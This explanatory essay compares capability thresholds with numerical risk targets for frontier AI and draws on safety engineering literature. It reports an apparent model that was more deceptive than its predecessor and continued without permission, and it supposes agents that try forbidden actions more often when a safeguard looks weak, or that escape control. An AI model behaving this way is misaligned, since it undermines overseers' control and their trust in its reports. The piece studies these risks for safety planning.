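AI developers mostly set capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with established safety-critical industries, which set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. It cites several papers from 2024 and 2025 that suggest using numerical risk levels and detailed harm scenarios to make capability thresholds more meaningful.

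*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The developer promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word, and had no criterion for accepting risks from misalignment. The evaluation recommends stating the maximum acceptable risk in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

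OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity also describes an ability. A model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements because it could not rule out that Astra had critical capabilities.

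A capability threshold can therefore lead to a firm decision without an estimate of p, but it doesn't limit how often a model may misuse its abilities. A model that can break into a well-protected system might try to do so in one task in ten or one in a billion. For such unauthorised actions, OpenAI refers to "a very high standard for alignment" but doesn't give a rate.

The European provisions that these papers discuss also set no general failure rate. Koessler and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires risk measures to take severity and probability into account. Its threshold for identifying models that may pose systemic risk is an amount of training computation, 10^25 operations. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Commission's 2025 framework for these models emphasises capabilities, tendencies such as hallucination, and the context of use. These categories can guide an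 assessment but don't determine how many failures are acceptable.

Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with a baseline such as human performance, an earlier model or a competitor's product. European transport regulators use a similar principle, that a new system should be at least as safe as the existing one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that repeated comparisons with a changing baseline can hide a gradual rise in total risk. If each new model failed 10% less often than the last but received twice as many messages, the number of failures would rise by 80% with each release.

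OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 may have been based partly on a comparison of this kind. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work to users. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them.

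Neither report gives a numerical limit, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* doesn't either. It reports that the new model was better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early, but also more likely to continue without permission. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of OpenAI's standard or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to its next model.

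### The case for and against numerical targets

The best reason to set a numerical limit is that a company can do it before it knows the test results. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide that its risks are acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance makes this motivated reasoning harder. Setting limits for different risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, would also help a company divide its safety budget sensibly between them.

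Littlewood and Strigini make a related argument about conventional software. They think it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical limits when engineers set such limits for the rest of a system. If the software is exempt, the total can look safe because it leaves out the part that engineers understand least.

Others argue that a number nobody can verify does more harm than good. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, thinks developers should stop claiming extremely low failure rates that they can't demonstrate. He says that he and his colleagues always find mistakes in arguments for accident rates below one per million hours. Even very good programming teams left about one defect in every 4,000 to 25,000 lines of code. Statistical testing wasn't enough to find the remaining defects, since about a third of the reported faults in one large study of IBM software would each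 cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years.

A strict target can also encourage companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each step towards a disaster, so that none of them can easily steer the final estimate. This helps only if the assessors don't share a bias. If an estimate multiplies five probabilities and each is half what it should be, the result will be 32 times too low.

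Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should currently inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or carry out further tests. This seems sensible while estimates are so unreliable, although it gives a company more room to ignore an inconvenient result.

Ladkin's objection is convincing against claims that a system has met a target, but less so against setting one. A developer can publish the target separately from the limit it has demonstrated. For example, OpenAI's replayed coding tasks support an upper bound of about one in 18,000 on the share of turns that form part of a misaligned plan. At 2.5 billion turns a day, a target of one such turn a year would be about 50 million times lower than that bound. Publishing both figures would show how much of the safety case depends on judgement.

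### Severity, reversibility and the whole system

A single target for all failures would be too strict for spelling mistakes or too lenient for disasters. Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Regulators in other industries already require accidents that kill more people to be less likely.

A reasonable target also depends on what people would use instead of the system. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a moderately reliable surgical robot, which could reduce the total risk because human surgeons also make mistakes. A medical chatbot could similarly be worth using at an error rate that would be unacceptable in an autopilot, if it did better than the help its users would otherwise get. This reasoning works less well for new dangers, such as an AI system escaping human control, because they don't replace an existing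 risk.

Reversible failures can have looser targets. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks a day and wrongly deletes files in one task out of 10,000, or 100 times a day. If backups restore the files in 99.9% of cases, about one permanent loss occurs every ten days. A company might accept that for ordinary documents. It couldn't accept the same rate for publishing instructions for a weapon, because nobody can reliably withdraw them.

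One reason to set the target for the whole system is that backups reduce permanent losses without changing the model. For computers in general, Littlewood and Strigini recommend that engineers first decide how safe the larger system must be, then calculate how reliable the computer within it needs to be. OpenAI also treats a model's alignment as only one layer of protection, and expects its other safeguards to detect and contain harmful actions quickly.

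Sizewell B has a simpler backup for its software, built from hard-wired circuits. Littlewood suggests that engineers might be able to prove that such a backup is perfect, or at least estimate the chance that it isn't. Suppose the software fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup has a flaw. Even if a flawed backup always failed when the software did, the estimated probability of both failing would be

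10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6.

Engineers couldn't easily test the combined system to that level, but they could gather evidence for each of the two numbers. The calculation assumes the software's failure rate is the same whether or not the backup has a flaw. That assumption could be wrong for an AI agent, which might attempt forbidden actions more often if it notices a weak safeguard. Its failure rate measured behind a strong safeguard would then underestimate its rate behind a weak one.

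As with a flawed chatbot version, the 1% applies once to the whole system. If an agent performs a million tasks a day and attempts a forbidden action in one out of 10,000, it makes 100 such attempts a day. A perfect safeguard would stop them all, but a flawed one might let them all through every day until someone found the flaw.
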